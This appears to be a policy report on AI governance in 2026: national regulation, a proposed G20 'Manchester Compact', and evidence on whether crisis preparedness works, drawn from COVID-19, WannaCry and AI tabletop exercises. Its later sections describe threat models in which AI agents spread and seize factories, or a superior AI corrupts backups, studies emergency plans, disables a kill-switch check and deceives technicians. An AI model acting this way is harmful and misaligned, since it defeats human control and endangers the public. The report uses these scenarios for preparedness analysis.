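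Recent incidents have affected when governments act. Britain set up its Cabinet Committee three days after the Department for Work and Pensions announced that it had taken services offline, and the EU banned "nudification" apps after an outcry over one chatbot. But similar events lead to different measures. The United States had at least as many incidents involving AI agents as Britain in 2026, and the White House responded mainly with voluntary agreements. The EU passed the AI Act in 2024, well before any of these incidents.

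Administrative capacity matters because a government can't enforce rules that its staff don't understand. Australia's A$29.9 million, about US$20 million, would fund Britain's AI Security Institute for only about three months. This gap probably helps explain why Britain tests frontier models before release while Australia depends more on others' results. Yet the US testing centre has a smaller annual budget than Britain's institute, though the US is far richer. Capacity is partly a political choice, so it can result from a country's priorities as well as shape them.

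Ten jurisdictions are too few to separate these causes properly, especially since some occur together. The United States has the most frontier developers and the strongest reasons to worry about China, so both explanations fit its reluctance to regulate equally well. Changes of government matter too. Trump revoked Biden's reporting rules in January 2025, although America's laws and industry were much the same as the day before.

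### What can a country without frontier developers control?

A country that trains no frontier models can still do a lot to limit the harm they cause there. It can require hospitals to keep offline backups, limit what AI agents may do in power stations, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. It can also inspect data centres on its soil and write better contracts, for example by requiring suppliers to give notice before withdrawing a model that a public service uses. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, reports that Narayan even advised people in Britain to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience".

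A government can set conditions for selling AI in its market. This works for the EU because few companies want to give up 450 million consumers. Singapore has only about six million people, so a developer might leave rather than comply.

The biggest decisions are made in the United States and China, where companies choose what to train and governments influence who may use it. When export controls forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable and Mythos models in June, foreign organisations lost access to models that could have helped them find software flaws. After the controls ended, Anthropic resumed its plan to offer Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, but the US Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again. Axios reports that the EU was still negotiating for access to Mythos in July, while using an OpenAI model made for cyber security. Omran Sharaf, an official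 from the United Arab Emirates, asked that trusted partners help to shape such controls instead of having them imposed.

Countries can reduce this dependence but not end it. Open-weight models are one fallback, since foreign governments can't withdraw them, but they are some months behind the best models. Useful expertise can also give a country influence. In *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) note that AISI was the only body outside the United States with early access to Mythos, and argue that Britain should also build companies that America and China need. Such early access proved fragile when the United States later blocked foreign testers.

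Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) recommends that Britain pool its efforts with other countries instead of trying to be self-sufficient. Sharing testers is an obvious first step. Canada, Japan and Australia could each study a different danger and exchange results, if a developer or the US government gave at least one of them the model. Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries, which could mean they don't have to hire the same scarce specialists.

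Dependence also affects diplomacy, because a government that needs American models to defend its hospitals has good reason to avoid a quarrel over how American companies build those models. Days before Burnham became prime minister, British diplomats were assuring Trump's officials that Burnham would not target American technology companies, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026). In September Burnham announced an AI defence partnership with the United States.

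### The Manchester Compact

Burnham wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The summit is due to take place in Manchester in November 2027. He has proposed four guardrails, paraphrased here:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
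3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. The public can trust that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

These aims so far have no thresholds, deadlines or penalties attached. The first is the hardest to meet, while the second and third are closer to existing practice in Europe and, in part, California. AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and these standards should show how much the guardrails would require.

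Burnham's compact will have to coexist with an agreement that favours the opposite approach. On 2 September, with the United States in the chair, G20 ministers endorsed *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), which call on members to preserve "national sovereignty" in governing new technology, use existing laws where possible, and limit new rules to gaps in those laws. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* reports that the ministers also announced an "AI Prosperity Compact", which supports training and partnerships with business and is unrelated to Burnham's.

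In the Carolina text, ministers also supported performance-based international standards and voluntary cooperation between countries. That wording leaves Britain room to pursue a shared test for whether people can stop an AI agent, but not a new international regulator.

Other governments' known positions mostly predate the four guardrails. Stan's *'Rise to this moment'* (2026) reports that Trump rejected global AI rules in September. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had said in February that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The State Department has been slightly more open. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reports that it saw "potential benefits" in working with other countries on some issues. Incident reports might be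 one such issue, since they concern harm that has already happened. G7 countries discussed sharing them at their 2026 meetings, according to the think tank Brookings.

In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which it would like to host in Shanghai, so it may support common rules while resisting British leadership. The EU is a more natural partner for Britain, but it will not accept a deal that weakens its AI Act. In July a Commission spokesperson said of talks with the Americans that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation".

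Burnham is following the example of Gordon Brown, who brought the G20 together on financial regulation after the 2008 crash. By 2009 the crash had visibly damaged every member's economy, and the United States wanted a joint response. Burnham is asking governments to act before a comparable disaster. He also needs consensus, so one large member could block him. His summit is almost a year away, and AI models could be much better at hacking by then.

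He could instead gather a coalition of willing countries. It would be easier to form, but without the United States and China it would include few of the developers whose models worry him. Its members could still require those developers to report serious incidents as a condition of selling to them. That would give the agreement some force, but it would probably be the kind of regulation Washington has been asking those countries to avoid.

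## Do preparedness plans reduce harm when disaster comes?

Preparation probably reduces harm from disasters, but there is little evidence that a written plan helps much by itself. No AI catastrophe has tested a national plan. The nearest evidence comes from COVID-19, a worldwide ransomware attack in 2017, the 2008 financial crisis, and exercises in which officials act out an AI emergency. This evidence is a fair guide to attacks and accidents that leave people in control, but a poor one to an AI system far more capable than the people trying to stop it.

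### Britain's plan for the wrong pandemic

A year before COVID-19 arrived, a British government review praised the country's "world-leading capabilities". As the virus spread, England's deputy chief medical officer called Britain an "international exemplar", according to the BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic*. The National (2024) reported that an estimated 230,000 people in Britain died of the disease.

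Hallett (2024), who chaired the public inquiry, concluded in *Module 1 report* that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Its only pandemic strategy was written for influenza in 2011, with too little thought given to preventing the disease from spreading, and officials virtually abandoned it when the pandemic came. They had no test-and-trace system they could expand quickly. They had rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, in 2016, but the government learned too little from its exercises. Hallett also criticised the "labyrinthine" emergency institutions, groupthink among advisers, and ministers who did not challenge the advice they received. Health and care services were running close to capacity before the pandemic, so few spare staff were available to carry out any plan.

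A government could make the same mistake if it prepared thoroughly for criminals who demand a ransom and then faced an AI agent that made no demands. Measures that work whatever the cause, such as tracing contacts in an epidemic or isolating infected computers in a hack, partly protect against guessing wrong. An inquiry into one country can't show how many lives a better plan would have saved, so researchers have compared countries.

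### Did better-prepared countries have fewer deaths?

The Global Health Security Index scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and on wider conditions such as the quality of government. It came out in October 2019, shortly before the coronavirus pandemic, and seemed to be a poor guide to how countries would fare. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* found that countries with higher scores tended to have more recorded deaths per million early in the pandemic. The correlation was +0.31, where zero means no relationship and +1 a perfect one. Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, found that the index did no better among OECD members, most of which are rich.

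These studies compared countries whose populations differed in age and which differed in how completely they recorded deaths. Suppose two countries have a million people each, and the virus kills 5% of infected people over 70 and 0.1% of everyone else. In the older country, a fifth of the people are over 70. Good preparation cuts infections there from a third of the population to a sixth, which reduces deaths from about 3,600 to 1,800. In the younger country, only 4% are over 70. It has not prepared, so a third of the population catches the virus and about 990 people die. If it records only one death in five, its official toll is about 200. The prepared country's official toll is then nine times as high, even though preparation saved about 1,800 lives there.

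*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* shows how correcting for missing deaths and age changes the relationship between preparedness and death rates. A 10% higher preparedness score was associated with a death rate about 3% higher after 300 days, based on reported deaths. After correcting for missing deaths, the rate was 7% lower, and after correcting for age as well, it was about 10% lower. Only the last figure approached statistical significance.

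Timing mattered too, because the virus reached many rich, well-connected countries first. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found a correlation of +0.52 in the larger EU countries and Britain early in the pandemic, no correlation by the end of 2020, and a correlation of −0.55 by July 2021.

*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) compared 183 countries' scores on the index with their excess deaths, the number above normal. The correlation was +0.11 before adjusting for age, and −0.39 once each country's excess deaths were divided by the number expected for a population with its age structure. After allowing for national income, a score five points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower, against a world average of 1.79. If that relationship were causal, ten extra points would cut the average country's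 excess deaths by a little under a quarter.

This finding calls for caution, partly because some of the researchers worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps to produce the index. The relationship also disappeared when the researchers used estimates of excess deaths from the World Health Organization or The Economist, which they say rely more on reported COVID-19 deaths. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), which covered 177 countries and also adjusted for age and under-reporting, found no meaningful link between 12 preparedness indices and either infections or the share of infected people who died.

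National wealth may explain much of the apparent benefit of preparedness. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 in countries with higher preparedness scores, but the link was weaker among advanced economies alone and among emerging economies alone. With only 59 countries in the sample, a real effect within each group would be harder to detect.

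Geography also complicates the comparison. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Boyd, Baker and Wilson separated 47 islands from 142 other jurisdictions. Among the non-islands, a jurisdiction with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people could expect about 27 fewer if it scored ten points higher on the index, after allowing for income and corruption. Islands did much better on average whatever their score, probably because they could close their borders. For a hospital, the nearest equivalent to closing borders is keeping its network off the internet.

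The studies agree more about what kind of preparation matters. Boyd and colleagues and Ledesma and colleagues both found the strongest link with the index's "risk environment" category, which includes effective government, public trust and inequality. Bollyky and colleagues estimated that if people everywhere had trusted each other at least as much as Danes do, the world might have had 40% fewer infections, provided that trust was the cause. Ledesma and colleagues also looked separately at having a national emergency plan and at having practised plans, but for each they could not rule out that it made no difference. The United States had the highest score, yet 40 of the 57 high-income countries had lower mortality ratios. It had plenty of laboratories and expertise, but its states followed different strategies and early rules delayed testing.

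### What helped in WannaCry and the financial crisis

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) looks for lessons for AI in the pandemic, the financial crisis and the WannaCry attack. It mainly examines whether a crisis leads governments to agree on new rules, but the cases also contain some evidence on whether preparation limited the damage.

In May 2017 WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It affected over a third of the trusts that run NHS hospitals and other services, and cost the health service £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Some trusts shut down their own computers as a precaution because central advice had not reached them in time.

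Companies and Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre exchanged information informally, which Chatham House thinks may have sped up the response. But the attack stopped spreading because an independent researcher bought an unregistered internet address that the program checked before spreading. No plan had provided for this, and although good channels let experts share such a discovery within minutes, they don't guarantee that anyone will make one. Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks afterwards, but little changed internationally because no institution had the authority or a prepared procedure. For AI, Chatham House recommends joint rapid-response teams from allied countries' AI security institutes, whose staff already know each other.

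In the 2008 financial crisis, the most useful preparation was that central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and many of the powers they needed to lend to failing banks and guarantee deposits. Even so, markets lost more than $2 trillion, and experts still dispute how successful the rescue was.

The rules on reserves came later, in the Basel III agreement. They concern capital, the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators raised the minimum for the most reliable kind from 2% to 4.5% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk, and added a buffer of 2.5%. At the old minimum, losses of £2 billion would have wiped out a bank with £100 billion of such assets, while the same bank with the full buffer could absorb £7 billion. The largest banks must hold still more, because their failure would do more damage.

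Banks entered the pandemic with more capital and mostly kept lending, although governments were also supporting their customers. Credit Suisse met its capital requirements, which are meant to absorb losses, but still collapsed in March 2023 because clients lost confidence and withdrew their money.

Spare staff, offline backups and guaranteed computing capacity would do a similar job in an AI emergency. Regulators could also require more from a supplier whose model thousands of hospitals use. They would have trouble deciding how much is enough because, unlike bank regulators, they have almost no records of past losses to work from.

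Chatham House also wants governments to draft agreements in advance. The United States drafted an amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, years before countries adopted it in 2016. But that amended an existing treaty, and AI has no equivalent treaty. An AI incident might also differ from the financial crisis, which hurt every major economy at once and spread in ways experts broadly understood. It might hurt only one country, whose leaders might suspect a rival.

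### Rehearsing an AI crisis

Exercises are the only way to see how officials would handle an AI catastrophe before one happens. In June 2024 CISA held the first US federal exercise on an attack involving AI, with Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia. Participants thought such an attack would need a different playbook from an ordinary hack, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). By October 2025 RAND had held 52 exercise sessions using nine scenarios, according to its researcher Rich Girven.

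Smith and colleagues ran one of these scenarios, Robot Insurgency, with people playing the president's advisers. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three sessions that RAND Europe developed with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In both exercises, the crisis worsens halfway through.

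| | Robot Insurgency | European exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Place | United States, four sessions | Germany, the Netherlands and France, one session each |
| Participants | 50 in total: 17 current or former officials and 33 analysts | 15 to 20 senior officials per session |
| First half | An unknown attacker hijacks vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems; 26 people die in Los Angeles | Criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for cyberattacks on a large scale |
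| Second half | A week later, investigators blame uncontrolled AI agents that have spread worldwide and begun taking over factories | A competitor's equally capable open-weight model appears, with few safeguards |
| What participants lacked | A quick way to identify the attacker; a list of vulnerable systems; a way to shut down only some of them; a plan | An agreed threshold for a crisis; a measure of how exposed services were; independent tests of the model; a fast way to agree on action with other countries |

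The American participants struggled most with attributing the attack. They wanted to mobilise against China if it was responsible, but they wanted its help to lock down networks if the cause was a runaway AI. They could hardly do both, so they looked for steps that made sense either way, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. In Europe, officials spent much of their time debating whether they faced a national crisis. They also depended on what the model's developer chose to tell them, and moving against that developer meant admitting that the government had backed a dangerous product.

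Both groups lacked information that they could have gathered beforehand, and exercises are most reliable at revealing such gaps. If experienced officials can't say who may disconnect a water company during a fictional attack, they have found a real gap. Exercises are much weaker evidence about how likely an attack is or how it would end, because the organisers write the scenario. Many American participants thought that an effective response to the rogue agents might be nearly impossible. But in the scenario those agents were already all over the world, so the participants' pessimism does not show that real agents could spread that far.

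A two-hour discussion cannot show whether engineers would find the right servers or whether hospital staff could work on paper for a week. Timed practical drills would be better evidence, especially if organisers fixed the problems, repeated the drills and compared the times. Britain's experience before COVID-19 shows the danger of not following up on an exercise.

### How an AI disaster might differ

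AI incidents could spread much faster than a disease. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* warns that a malfunction could cross connected networks in minutes. COVID-19 cases in Britain doubled roughly every three days in March 2020, so a day's delay let the epidemic grow by about a quarter. WannaCry, which was ordinary malware, infected 200,000 computers in a day. If it began on one computer and grew at a steady rate, the number of infected machines doubled about every 80 minutes. Committees can't respond that quickly. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, want the EU to monitor AI agents in real time and invest in defences that use AI themselves.

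A second difference is that organisations share suppliers. EU countries took in one another's patients during the pandemic, which worked because their hospitals weren't all overwhelmed at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from one security company, CrowdStrike, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world within hours. If every hospital in a region relied on the same AI model, a failure in that model could leave none of them able to help the others.

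An AI system might also adapt to the response. WannaCry kept checking the same internet address after the researcher had bought it, but a capable AI agent could notice that it had stopped spreading and remove the check. Viruses and criminals also adapt, but an agent could do so within seconds, and it might understand what the responders were trying to do.

Some differences favour the defenders. Technicians can restore a hospital's records from a clean copy, and a software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, whereas the first COVID-19 vaccines took most of a year.

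### The limits of resilience

Resilience depends on the damage stopping while people still control what they need to rebuild. An AI system far better than people at planning might prevent both. It could quietly corrupt backups for months, study the emergency plans that governments publish, and wait until it no longer needed human help before doing anything alarming. It could then exploit the recovery, for example by sending technicians false instructions. If it killed everyone or took control permanently, there would be no recovery, and money spent preparing for one would have been wasted. On this view, the only useful measures are those that keep people from building such a system.

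Supporters of resilience can reply that most plausible disasters fall well short of this. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) grades loss of control by severity and duration, from a mere deviation to a permanent loss. The incidents of 2026 were at the mild end, and people contained them. A more dangerous agent would still need servers, money and electricity, and good defences could expose it or slow it down while it gathered them. Some safeguards also don't require anyone to outwit it. No AI can hack a printed drug chart or a generator that has no network connection, though it might deceive the people who use them.

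This is a good argument for spending money on resilience, but it does not show that prevention can wait. A rare disaster can cause most of the deaths. If 999 AI disasters killed 1,000 people each and one killed all eight billion, that one would account for more than 99.9% of the deaths. Mild cases may also become less typical. Stix and colleagues expect that, unless governments and companies intervene, AI systems will become increasingly likely to have the means to cause a serious loss of control.

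They recommend limiting where AI systems are used, what those systems can access and what they may do without approval. For example, a hospital could keep its AI agent away from its backups so that an ordinary malfunction couldn't destroy its records. This would also put one more barrier in the way of a much more capable system, though perhaps a weak one.
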